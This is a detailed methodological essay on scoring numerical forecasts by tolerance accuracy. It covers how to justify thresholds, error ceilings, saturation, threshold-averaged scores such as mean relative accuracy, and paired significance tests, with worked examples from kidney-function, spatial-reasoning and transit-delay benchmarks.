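An evaluator can justify a tolerance by the consequences of a miss, the measurement error in the actual values, the variation that no forecast can predict, how accurately people forecast, or precedent. These often lead to different tolerances.

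### What a miss costs

The best reason to set a threshold at a particular value is that larger errors would lead to worse decisions. The error grid for glucose meters fits this criterion closely, but most tolerances fit it only roughly, because the same percentage error can be harmless for one item and serious for another.

For example, doctors grade kidney function in stages, with boundaries at 60, 45 and 30 on the usual scale. If the true value is 60, an estimate within 30% of it can be anywhere from 42 to 78. That range covers three stages, which can mean different drug doses and follow-up. The 30% tolerance is probably best understood as a minimum standard for comparing formulas, not as a guarantee that an individual estimate is safe to act on.

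Kochnev and colleagues use their predictions to stop training networks that look unpromising. Suppose they stop every network with a predicted accuracy below 60%. A prediction of 75% for a network that would reach 90% is 15 points off, but the network keeps training, so the error does no harm. A prediction of 59% for a network that would reach 62% is only 3 points off, but it stops a network that would have passed the cutoff. Tolerance accuracy at 5 points counts the first prediction as wrong and the second as correct. For this purpose, the share of correct stopping decisions would be a better measure than either tolerance.

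Sometimes we can work out what a tolerance guarantees. If two numbers are read with errors below 1%, their order is certain to be correct whenever they differ by more than about 2%. Someone who only needs to order numbers that differ by 20% or more could accept errors of up to 9%. In practice, the probes in the number-reading study could not order two numbers better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%.

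The angle-grinder study uses a 2% tolerance to compare models and separate limits to judge whether a tool is still fit for use. Each measurement has its own limit, the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations, and the study predicts the probability of exceeding it. According to the paper, these limits also need to be justified for the application before anyone relies on them.

### Error in the measured truth

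Tolerance accuracy treats the recorded value as exact, but recorded values often contain measurement error. If that error is about as large as the tolerance, even a forecaster who predicts the true value will often be scored as wrong.

Suppose the recorded values scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of 5% on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who always gives the true value would then score about 95% at a threshold of 0.1, 68% at 0.05 and 31% at 0.02. At 0.02, the score would mostly measure the quality of the instruments.

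Repeated direct measurements of one person's kidney function can easily differ by several per cent. This variation rules out a tolerance of 1% or 2% but not one of 10%, so the 30% tolerance must have some other basis.

The reference distances in ROAM-Bench are rounded to whole metres, so a real distance of 2.45 metres becomes 2. A purely relative tolerance of 20% would allow an error of only 0.4 metres and reject the exact answer of 2.45. The absolute allowance of 2 metres prevents this.

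### The spread that no forecast can remove

Outcomes also vary for reasons that nobody can know in advance, which limits how high tolerance accuracy can be. For the lognormal distribution, this limit has a simple formula.

The top of a forecast's tolerance band is $(1+\tau)/(1-\tau)$ times the bottom, so half its width on the logarithmic scale is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The best forecast centres the band on the median. If the logarithm of the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$, the band then extends $h/\sigma$ standard deviations to each side, and the highest possible accuracy is

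$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, $h$ is 0.310, $\Phi(0.310)$ is 0.622, and the ceiling is 24%.

| Spread of the outcome | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 68% | 99.8% | 100% |
| σ = 0.2 | 38% | 88% | 99% |
| σ = 0.5 | 16% | 46% | 73% |
| σ = 1 | 8% | 24% | 42% |
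| σ = 2 | 4% | 12% | 22% |

If $\sigma$ is 1, a model that gets only 7% of its forecasts within 10% is close to the best possible, while a model that gets 95% within 30% is doing worse than it should if $\sigma$ is 0.1.

Here $\sigma$ is the spread that remains after the forecaster has used all the available information, and it is rarely known. The errors of the best existing model give an upper limit for it, because a better model may have smaller errors. Repeated outcomes under the same conditions would give a better estimate, but they aren't available for posts, since the same post can't be published twice to the same audience.

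The ceiling can vary widely within one paper, as it does in the work of Xie and colleagues. In their main test, the data come from known physics equations, so the right formula reproduces every value, and their best method gets 95.8% of its predictions within 10% of the true value. They also used the method to find a formula that predicts how many charging cycles a lithium-ion battery will last from measurements of its first 100 cycles. On 40 batteries not used to find the formula, the root mean squared error was 0.077 in the base-10 logarithm of the number of cycles, which is a typical error of about 19%. If the errors followed a bell curve on that scale, only about 43% of the predictions would be within 10%. The formula could still be very good, since the early measurements may not capture some of the differences in battery life.

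The same formula makes standards from different fields comparable. Each combination of a tolerance and a required share implies a largest spread of errors with which an unbiased method could still pass:

| Standard | Largest σ that passes |
|---|---|
| Glucose meters: 95% within 15%, for values from 100 mg/dL | 0.08 |
| Kidney function: 90% within 30% | 0.19 |
| Kidney function: 75% within 30% | 0.27 |
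| Air quality: 50% within a factor of two | 1.03 |

The air-quality standard allows about 13 times the spread of the glucose standard. Air-quality models predict average concentrations, while a sensor records whatever the wind carries past it, so even an excellent model will be far off on many individual observations. A glucose meter measures a drop of the patient's blood, so it does not have this source of error. *Air quality model performance evaluation* (Chang and Hanna, 2004) bases the 50% mark on what good models had achieved in field experiments. It also describes the factor-of-two share as the most robust of its measures, because very high and very low values have little influence on it.

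A pass mark can also be unreachable unless the threshold is very large. With a $\sigma$ of 1, an evaluator would need a threshold of 0.93 for 90% of forecasts to count as accurate, and the forecast that scores best at that threshold is only 37% of the median. Raising the threshold to get acceptable scores therefore brings back the incentive to forecast low.

### How well people do

When the best achievable accuracy is unknown, human performance can show whether a tolerance is reasonable. Ran and colleagues asked two people to estimate 20 distances, 20 floor areas and 20 gap widths from images that showed the relevant objects but gave no depth information. They scored the 120 estimates with the benchmark's tolerances, then with tolerances three-quarters and half as large.

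| Tolerance | Distance | Floor area | Gap width | All human estimates | GPT-6-astra, same 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.5% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Three-quarters | 82.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Half | 62.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |

At the full tolerance, human estimates pass more than 90% of the time, so a model's low score can't be explained by the task being impossible. The median error of the human estimates was 10.6%, and only slightly more than half of them pass when the tolerance is halved.

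The last column combines the three types of task for GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the seven that Ran and colleagues tested. People score higher than the model at the full tolerance and much lower at half. The conditions weren't the same, since the model had to find the objects itself but could also move around and use sensor readings. Still, the choice of tolerance changes whether people or the model appear better at judging space. The ranking probably reverses because GPT-6-astra is usually very close but sometimes badly wrong, whereas people are usually moderately close.

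A threshold based on human performance reflects the accuracy people can achieve rather than the accuracy the task needs. A robot that overestimates a gap by 9 centimetres is scored as correct but may hit the furniture. People can also be a poor guide in tasks they do badly, such as guessing how many shares a post will get, because a tolerance wide enough to accept most of their guesses would be too wide to be useful.

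### Precedent

Evaluators most often choose a threshold because an earlier paper used it. Popularity researchers adopted 0.3 and 0.5 this way, and software engineers have kept the 25% of PRED(25) for decades. The one real advantage of copying a threshold is that new results can be compared with published ones, provided that the data and the formula are also the same. An evaluator who changes from 10% to 8%, even for a good reason, can no longer compare results directly with those published at 10%.

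A threshold can become too loose to distinguish models as they improve, and this has happened in depth estimation. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) reported 61.1% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth on a standard set of indoor scenes, 88.7% within $1.25^2$ and 97.1% within $1.25^3$. Ten years later, the model Depth Anything reached 98.4% at 1.25 on the same data. That leaves only 1.6 percentage points for further improvement, and the two looser thresholds leave even less.

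A threshold copied from earlier work may not suit the new data. A 5% margin makes sense for values that a program reads off a chart, because the right answer is on the page. The same formula can be applied to a forecast of next month's sales of a new product, but a 5% margin would make little sense there.

### Thresholds that are too tight or too loose

If a threshold is too tight, nearly every model scores close to zero, and if it is too loose, nearly every model scores close to 100%. In either case, the measure can't distinguish between models that differ a great deal.

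Most models scored near the bottom of the scale on the gap widths in ROAM-Bench. Five of the seven scored between 5% and 15% at the full tolerance, which is one to three correct answers out of 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 10% at all three tolerances, but GPT-5.6-sol's average error was 49 centimetres and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 25. An evaluator who looked only at the accuracies would miss this roughly twofold difference.

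The probes for reading numbers have a similar problem on real text. Their median error was about 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, a 1% tolerance would accept roughly 23% of the readings on the prompts but only 3% on the papers. The low score on the papers may be fair if the question is whether the encoding is precise, because it isn't. But the tolerance would barely distinguish a probe with a median error of 19% from one with 30%, since both would score close to zero.

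Saturation at the top is easier to overlook because high scores look like success. In the angle-grinder study, all three types of neural network had an accuracy of 1.0000 on the same three of the nine measurements, two of which were temperatures. The average error for the gearbox temperature was 0.026 degrees, while the 2% tolerance at 50°C is 1 degree, about 40 times as large. The model's errors could have been many times larger without lowering its accuracy.

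The third measurement, the play in one of the bearings, barely changed in the test data, so any forecast near its usual value was within 2%. The accuracy was perfect, but R² was only 0.34, so the model explained about a third of what little variation there was. Motor speed had the lowest accuracy of the nine, 0.8675, but an R² of 0.9924. Judged by accuracy alone, the bearing forecast is the best and the speed forecast the worst.

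Saturated measurements also shrink the differences between models when scores are averaged. The best type of network had a mean accuracy of 0.9652 over the nine measurements and the worst had 0.9448. Almost nine-tenths of that small gap came from motor current and motor speed. On speed alone, the same two types scored 0.8675 and 0.7524.

The study's separate failure limits were also so loose that only motor current exceeded its limit often enough to analyse. The test data contained fewer than two failures for each of the other eight measurements, too few to check whether the predicted probabilities of failure were right.

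Kochnev and colleagues applied the same tolerance to eight data sets of very different difficulty, which raises a related problem. On one set of celebrity photographs, the root mean squared error of the predicted accuracies was only 0.05, so most predictions must have been within 10 percentage points, but the correlation between predicted and true accuracy was just 0.21. Nearly all the networks probably ended up about equally accurate on this task, so predictions could fall within tolerance while giving little indication of which network was better. On another set, the predictor had a much larger error, 0.24, but was more useful for choosing between networks, with a correlation of 0.50.

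A pass-or-fail rule can saturate in the same way. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI investment advisers on simulated investors who trade through the real history of the Chinese fund market. An adviser that breaks the compliance rules, for instance by promising guaranteed returns, gets a total score of zero. All eight advisers passed, including three simple rule-based ones, so the rule did not affect the ranking, though it is still worth having as a safeguard.

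### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

On the five items, A's tolerance accuracy is 0.8 for every threshold from 0.05 to just under 3, and it rises to 1 at 3, where its one bad forecast counts as correct. B's is 0 below 0.4 and 1 from 0.4 upwards. A therefore scores higher at any threshold from 0.05 to just under 0.4, and B scores higher from 0.4 to just under 3. Someone who has seen the forecasts and wants to promote B can choose 0.5, a threshold with published precedents, and the resulting table would not look suspicious.

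Real models can also change rank when the tolerance changes. At the full tolerance in ROAM-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 got 70% of the distances right and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 40%. At half the tolerance, Opus got 30% and Sonnet 35%. Opus's median error was 0.875 times the full tolerance, so many of its answers were only just acceptable and failed under a slightly stricter rule. GPT-6-astra's median error was 0.225 times the tolerance, and it scored 85% at all three tolerance settings.

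The reversals are weak evidence about which model is better. Each type of task has only 20 items, so one answer changes a score by 5 percentage points. Ran and colleagues found five pairs of models that swapped places on distance or floor area, some at more than one setting or on more than one of the benchmark's measures. They could not rule out chance as the cause of any of these swaps. The ranking over all 250 tasks stayed the same at each tolerance, apart from one tie that broke, but this is limited reassurance because the tolerances affect only 60 of those tasks.

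Even if the threshold doesn't change which model wins, it can change how large the lead appears, so an author could describe the same improvement as dramatic or moderate. Kochnev and colleagues compared two versions of their predictor. At the 5% tolerance, about 50% of the first version's predictions were correct and 12.3% of the second's, a ratio of about four to one. At 10%, the figures were about 75% and 45.0%, less than two to one.

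Doubling the tolerance from 5% to 10% almost quadrupled the second version's share of correct predictions. If small errors were more common than large ones, the share could at most have doubled. Many of that version's errors must therefore be between 5% and 10%, probably because its predictions were systematically too high or too low. If so, adjusting them all by a constant might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

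An evaluator can avoid the suspicion of choosing a convenient threshold by fixing it before running the models, or by choosing it on data not used in the final comparison. Reporting scores at several thresholds chosen in advance gives readers a further check.

Gong and colleagues took this kind of precaution with other cut-offs. Before evaluating any adviser, they and financial experts set the dates that divide the market's history into falling, sideways and rising periods, and they did not use the periods to tune anything. Experts also chose the three indicators for judging whether the simulated investors behave like real ones: portfolio risk, how strongly buying responds to market movements, and how strongly selling does. Gong and colleagues adjusted the simulation on 80% of a group of 7,199 real users and tested it on the other 20%.

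The simulation's overall realism score, which also accounts for its dialogue, was 0.884. Fixing the indicators in advance makes this score harder to manipulate, but it doesn't show that 0.884 is high enough to support conclusions about real investors. Simplified versions of the simulation scored between 0.719 and 0.759, which makes the result easier to interpret.

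## Scoring over several thresholds

Accuracy at a single threshold does not show how models would compare at another. An evaluator can report accuracy at every threshold as a curve, or average it over a range of thresholds to get one number.

### The regression error characteristic curve

In *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, Bi and Bennett (2003) proposed plotting tolerance accuracy against the threshold. They modelled the plot on the ROC curve, which shows how a classifier's correct detections and false alarms change as its cut-off moves. To draw their curve, the evaluator sorts the $n$ errors from smallest to largest and raises the curve by $1/n$ at each one. The curve's height at any threshold is the share of errors no larger than it, so the curve is the cumulative distribution of the errors. Bi and Bennett used absolute and squared errors, but the method also works with relative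 errors.

On the five items, A's curve rises to 0.8 at a threshold of 0.05 and to 1 at 3, while B's jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.4, crossing A's. According to Bi and Bennett, a long flat stretch near the top, like A's, is typical of data with outliers. A curve that starts flat and then climbs steeply, like B's, suggests a bias, meaning that most forecasts miss in the same direction. B's forecasts are all too low, and multiplying them by 5/3 would make them perfect.

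The area above each curve is the model's MAPE. For A it is $1 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 2.95 = 0.64$, and for B it is $1 \times 0.4 = 0.40$. This holds for any test set of $n$ items, because an item with relative error $r$ lowers the curve by $1/n$ at every threshold from 0 to $r$ and so adds $r/n$ to the area. If the same accuracies are plotted against the squared threshold, the area above the curve is the MRSE.

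Bi and Bennett describe the area as a slightly low estimate of the expected error. For the best model in an industrial example, the area was 0.2209 and the MAE 0.2215. The gap arises because they join the points with sloping lines instead of steps, which makes the curve too high between points. They attribute it to errors larger than any in the sample, but a sample average also lacks those errors and isn't biased. The gap is negligible on a large test set, but on the five items the sloping lines would cut A's area from 0.64 to 0.325.

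The curve also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. *ROC curves for regression* proposes plotting overestimation against underestimation to show this. A's errors are all overestimates, totalling 68.5 units, while B's are all underestimates, totalling 500.8 units. The R package *auditor* draws both kinds of plot.

If the horizontal axis extends too far, the curves of all the good models bunch together in the top left corner. Bi and Bennett end the axis at the largest error of a baseline that always forecasts the mean. This doesn't suit relative errors. The mean of the five true values is 250.4, and forecasting it for the smallest item gives a relative error of 124, so everything of interest about A and B would occupy the leftmost 2.5% of the plot.

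### From bands to averages

Averaging tolerance accuracy over a range of thresholds shows how closely it is related to MAPE. Take one item with relative error $r$ and let the threshold $\tau$ run from 0 to some maximum $T$. The forecast is wrong at every threshold below $r$ and correct from $r$ up to $T$. If $r$ is less than $T$, it is therefore correct over a stretch of length $T - r$, and otherwise it is never correct:

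$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathbb{1}[r \le \tau]\,d\tau = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{T}\right).$$

Averaging over all items gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Acc}(\tau)\,d\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r_i}{T}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(r_i, T).$$

The last sum is MAPE with every relative error capped at $T$. If $T$ is larger than every error in the test set, the score is $1 - \text{MAPE}/T$, which ranks models exactly as MAPE does. A smaller $T$ limits how much a single bad forecast can add to the sum.

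| Maximum threshold T | Average accuracy of A | Average accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1.8 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

B's average accuracy passes A's when the maximum threshold reaches 1.8, although B is more accurate at each single threshold from 0.4 upward. B passes A later on the average because the average includes its poor results at the tight thresholds, which its better results at looser thresholds must first offset.

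The evaluator can also give some thresholds more weight than others. An item's score is then the total weight on thresholds of at least $r$. Tolerance accuracy puts all the weight on one threshold, and MAPE spreads it evenly over all of them. If the weight grows in proportion to the threshold, up to $T$, the item's score falls with the squared relative error, as $1 - r^2/T^2$, and is 0 when $r$ exceeds $T$. Tolerance accuracy, MAPE and MRSE differ only in how they weight the accuracy at each threshold.

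The maximum threshold $T$ also affects which forecasts score well. For the lognormal outcome with a median of 100, the best forecast at a single threshold $\tau$ is $100\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$. The best forecast for an average over thresholds up to 0.5 is therefore between 86.6 and 100, however uncertain the outcome is. Once $T$ exceeds 1, a forecast of zero scores above zero, and at $T = 1.8$ it scores 0.44 on every item.

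### Mean relative accuracy

Researchers who test vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, commonly use a score of this kind. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, introduced it as mean relative accuracy. Their benchmark, VSI-Bench, has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes, including the size of a room or the distance between a keyboard and a television. Exact matching would mark nearly every such answer wrong, and they considered a single threshold too narrow. They therefore averaged over ten, using "confidence thresholds" $\theta$ of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95:

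$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right].$$

A confidence threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a tolerance of 5%, and 0.50 to a tolerance of 50%. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a benchmark on the sizes and speeds of objects in videos, compares the measure to one from object detection that averages over several thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one.

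Because the ten tolerances are evenly spaced, an item's score equals $\max(0, 1 - r/0.5)$ rounded up to the next tenth. The unrounded formula is the average over all tolerances up to 0.5. An answer that is 22% off scores 0.56 on the unrounded formula and 0.6 on mean relative accuracy.

Versions of the measure differ slightly. *RSLiveBench-UAV* uses the same ten tolerances but counts an error equal to the tolerance as correct, and applies the score only when the true value is positive. *SpatialEvo* (2026), a method for training models on spatial questions, also counts such errors as correct but uses eleven tolerances from 5% to 50%.

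| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tolerances, error must be less than the tolerance (VSI-Bench) | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Ten tolerances, error may equal the tolerance (RSLiveBench-UAV) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Eleven tolerances, error may equal the tolerance (SpatialEvo) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| All tolerances from 0 to 50% | 0.72 | 0.20 |

These gaps are unusually large because every error of A and B except A's worst falls exactly on a tolerance. Even the first row depends on the software. In double-precision arithmetic, 1 − 0.95 is slightly more than 0.05, so a program that follows the VSI-Bench formula literally would accept A's 5% errors at the tightest tolerance and give A a score of 0.80.

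Mean relative accuracy has spread quickly. *EvoSpatial* (2026) tests a system on 18 benchmarks, seven of which use the measure for their numerical questions. *QuantiPhy* prefers it to MAPE because outliers can dominate an average percentage error, whereas no answer can score below zero on mean relative accuracy. It also notes that true values are often ambiguous. A person's height depends on whether one includes the shoes, and a cup's diameter on whether one measures the inner or the outer rim. Full credit requires an error below 5%, though, so larger ambiguities still lower the score. If the inner rim is 7.4 centimetres across and the outer rim 8, someone who measures the wrong one scores 0.9.

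The score is hard to convert into a typical error. On *QuantiPhy*, people averaged 55.6 out of 100 and the best model in the 2025 study, ChatGPT-5.1, averaged 53.1. A score of 50 could mean that half the answers are exact and the other half useless, or that every answer is between 25% and 30% off.

Scoring over several thresholds can also reward answers that make little use of the question. In one *QuantiPhy* experiment, models answered 161 questions with the video removed, leaving only the text, which gives one measurement such as the length of a car. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 56.1 with the video and 39.0 without it. The older ChatGPT-5 scored higher without the video (50.8) than with it (34.2). *QuantiPhy* concludes that the models rely on general knowledge about typical sizes and speeds. The measure is probably part of the reason for these scores, since a tolerance of up to 50% gives some credit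 to almost any sensible guess. For example, someone who always gave the length of a car as 4.7 metres would score at least 0.8 for every car between about 4.1 and 5.5 metres long.

Small counts have the opposite problem. Under the rule in *RSLiveBench-UAV*, a count that is off by one vehicle scores 10 out of 100 if there are two vehicles, 70 if there are five and 100 if there are twenty. *SpatialEvo* scores counts by absolute error instead, giving 1 for an exact answer, 0.3 for a miss of one and 0.1 for a miss of two. True values near zero still need special treatment. *From Indoor to Open World* (2025), which uses the ten-tolerance measure for videos of outdoor scenes, adds a small threshold for cases where little or nothing moves.

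### Partial credit and the transit-delay study

*Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* trains and evaluates models using several thresholds. The models use the text of service alerts to predict how many minutes a disruption in New York's public transit will last. The data cover 21,092 events since April 2020. Half of them lasted 13 minutes or less, but the mean was 42.6 minutes and the longest lasted over 60 hours.

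The study reports accuracy at tolerances of 5, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, whatever the length of the delay. For each tolerance $c$ it also reports a "soft" accuracy that gives partial credit inside the band:

$$\text{soft}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{c}\right).$$

This is the formula derived above with minutes in place of relative errors, so soft accuracy at 10 minutes is the average of ordinary accuracy over all tolerances from 0 to 10 minutes. The study's best model at 5 minutes had a soft accuracy of 0.218 at that tolerance, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 0.471 at 5 minutes to 0.601 at 10. Its ordinary accuracy therefore averaged 0.218 over the first five minutes and about 0.536, the midpoint of 0.471 and 0.601, over the next five. The mean of these two averages is 0.377, the soft accuracy the study reports at 10 minutes.

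The researchers trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a numerical reward for each. They compared these with two support vector regression models, which ignore errors below a set size during training. One used counts of the word fragments in each alert, and the other used features, such as the type of incident, that a language model had extracted from the text.

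| Model | Within 5 min | Within 10 min | Within 30 min | Within 60 min | Within 120 min | MAE (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 0.471 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.931 | 39.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.637 | 0.807 | 0.876 | 0.934 | 38.5 |
| Support vector regression, word fragments | 0.349 | 0.563 | 0.813 | 0.899 | 0.954 | 30.9 |
| Support vector regression, extracted features | 0.334 | 0.555 | 0.826 | 0.901 | 0.945 | 35.7 |
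| Always the mean duration | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.376 | 0.914 | 0.947 | 50.6 |

The language models have higher accuracy at thresholds of 5 and 10 minutes, and the regressions do at 30 minutes and above. The regressions also have a lower MAE, which is the area above the accuracy curve over all thresholds. The lead in soft accuracy changes at a larger threshold than the lead in ordinary accuracy, as it did for A and B. Qwen still leads in soft accuracy at 30 minutes, by 0.614 to 0.597, and falls behind only at 60.

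At 60 minutes, always forecasting the mean beats every trained model. The mean is about 43 minutes, which is within an hour of any delay shorter than about 103 minutes, and most delays are far shorter, so accuracy at this tolerance is almost no indication of skill. At tight tolerances the mean is a poor baseline, because few delays last close to 43 minutes. A constant forecast of 10 minutes would be within 10 minutes of every delay of up to 20 minutes, or more than half of all delays. Qwen's 0.637 and the regressions' 0.56 are much less impressive compared with that forecast than with the mean's 0.074.

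The reward matters as much as the score. With a tolerance of $\delta$ minutes and an error of $e$, the researchers compared an all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

$$\text{reward} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{e}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the partial credit of soft accuracy, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is the squared version. As $\alpha$ grows it approaches an all-or-nothing reward, which is the same for a wrong answer whether or not it was close. For an error of 5 minutes and a $\delta$ of 10, the reward is 0.29 with $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.5 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.75 with $\alpha = 2$. Replacing Qwen's graded reward with the all-or-nothing one lowered its accuracy by a relative 10.6% at 5 minutes and 14.0% at 10.

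For Llama with $\alpha = 2$, raising the training tolerance $\delta$ from 10 to 30 minutes cut its accuracy at 5 minutes by 11.3% and improved its MAE by 2.9%. Part of the language models' lead at tight tolerances therefore comes from training on a reward that resembles the test. The researchers also chose the best run for each language model from a large set, but this can't explain the lead at 5 minutes, because even the weakest variant in their comparison tables scored about 0.37, above the 0.349 of the best regression.

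The durations used as ground truth are a weaker point because the alerts don't record how long an event lasted. A language model read each series of alerts eight times, and a vote across the readings decided which alert marked the end. The researchers left out events with no clear end. An error of a few minutes in these durations would matter a great deal at a tolerance of 5 minutes but hardly at all at 120.

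### The choice of range and weights

Averaging over thresholds removes the need to defend a single one, but the average still depends on where the range ends and how the thresholds are spaced, and readers are less likely to question those choices. In the transit results, the spacing changes which model scores higher. Averaging the five accuracies in the table gives 0.737 for Qwen and 0.716 for the better regression. Averaging evenly over all tolerances from 0 to 120 minutes, which is soft accuracy at 120, gives 0.819 for Qwen and 0.830 for the regression. The underlying accuracy curves are the same, but the first average gives 40% of its weight to the tolerances of 5 and 10 minutes, while the second gives only 8% to all tolerances up to 10 minutes.

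Scores for angles vary just as much. *RSLiveBench-UAV* averages accuracy at 5, 10 and 15 degrees. *HumanPhys* (2026), a benchmark on physical measurements from images, uses ten relative tolerances for most quantities but 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 degrees for angles. An answer that is 12 degrees off scores 0.33 on the first scale and 0.8 on the second. For locations on a map, *RSLiveBench-UAV* uses 1, 10 and 100 kilometres, so reducing an error from 99 kilometres to 11 leaves the score at 0.33.

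Averaging has advantages over an arbitrary single threshold. Small shifts in a model's forecasts change the score less. For example, models that always forecast 61% and 59% of the true value score 1 and 0 at a threshold of 0.4, but their mean relative accuracies are 0.3 and 0.2. A conventional range also gives authors less room to pick a favourable threshold after seeing the results. However, the convention is not tailored to any particular use. VSI-Bench's range of 5% to 50% is now used for room sizes, car lengths and the speeds of falling balls. When a specific tolerance has a justification, averaging it with others only dilutes it. *SQuID* (2026), a benchmark on satellite images, measured how much people's answers vary and used this to set one tolerance for each type of question.

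The choice of weights can change the ranking of two models only if their curves cross, which Bi and Bennett prove for the choice between MAE and mean squared error. If one curve is never below the other, that model's smallest error is no larger than the other's smallest, its second smallest no larger than the other's second smallest, and so on. Whatever the weights, that model does at least as well on any average of a penalty that never decreases as the error grows. This includes MAPE, MRSE and tolerance accuracy at every threshold. Plotting the curves therefore shows whether the choice of weights could change the ranking, although a small gap between them may still be due to chance.

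A logarithmic axis for relative error keeps both 5% and 300% errors visible. If there is no room for a plot, accuracy at four or five thresholds, with the MAPE beside it, gives most of the same information. Neither shows which items a model gets wrong, such as whether the large errors fall on small or large true values. Torgo (2005), in *Regression Error Characteristic Surfaces*, addressed this by adding the size of the true value as another axis, turning the curve into a surface.

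## Comparing two forecasting models

An evaluator who fixes the threshold, the quantity to forecast, the measures and the test set before seeing the results can't choose them to favour a preferred model.

### Choices to make in advance

The evaluator has to choose what the models will forecast, such as a post's final number of shares or only its growth from now on. The models should also all be trained to minimize the error measure used to score them. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method by MAE but train their own method on absolute error and the competitors on squared error.

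Three measures give a reader most of what they need to compare two models: one of typical error, such as the median relative error; one that is sensitive to large errors, such as MRSE; and tolerance accuracy. Each also needs a baseline, so the table includes two constant forecasts alongside models A and B for the five items. One always predicts the median, 40, and the other always predicts 2.42, the constant that minimizes MRSE.

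| Forecast | Median relative error | MRSE | Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Always 40 | 0.96 | 74.3 | 0.2 |
| Always 2.42 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0 |

A's MRSE looks excellent compared with that of a forecaster who always predicts the median, but always predicting 2.42 would give an MRSE less than half of A's. The baseline therefore has to suit the measure. In a real comparison, its value should come from the training data, since a forecaster could not know the median of the test items.

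For a time series, the usual baseline is the naïve forecast, which repeats the last value, or the value from the same season a year earlier if the series is seasonal. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the last value is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series whose changes are pure noise. Any model that beats it on such a series has done so by chance.

The results should also include how many true values were zero, how many forecasts were infinite, missing or unreadable, and how the evaluator scored these cases.

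Breaking errors down by the size of the true value helps show where they come from, as it did for citations to journals, but it is a poor way to choose between two models. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulate outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A well-informed forecaster gives the expected value of each outcome, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over 10,000 outcomes, the well-informed forecaster has an MAE of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. Among the outcomes above 1.64, which are the largest 5%, the extremist has the lower MAE, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

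A model that always forecasts high will look good on cases selected because the outcome was high. Likewise, testing only on posts that got one or two shares favours a model that forecasts low for everything. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead. But two models' forecasts would produce different groups, so when comparing models it is probably simpler to group cases by something known in advance, such as last year's citation count.

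### Testing a difference in tolerance accuracy

Suppose models C and D forecast the same 1,000 items, and C gets 480 within the tolerance while D gets 510. Tolerance accuracy is a proportion, so the simplest test compares 48% and 51% as if they came from independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then 2.2 percentage points, and the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally accurate, is 0.18.

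That test ignores the fact that both models faced the same items. A paired test uses the four possible results for each item, and the same two totals can come from very different results:

| Result for the item | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 420 | 280 |
| Only C correct | 60 | 200 |
| Only D correct | 90 | 230 |
| Both wrong | 430 | 290 |
| p-value | 0.014 | 0.15 |

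The p-values come from McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends for comparing two classifiers. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better, so the test uses only the others. If $b$ is the number that only C gets right and $c$ the number that only D gets right, the test statistic is

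$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The statistic is $30^2/150 = 6.0$ for the similar models and $30^2/430 = 2.1$ for the dissimilar ones. A gap of 30 is surprising among 150 disagreements but not among 430.

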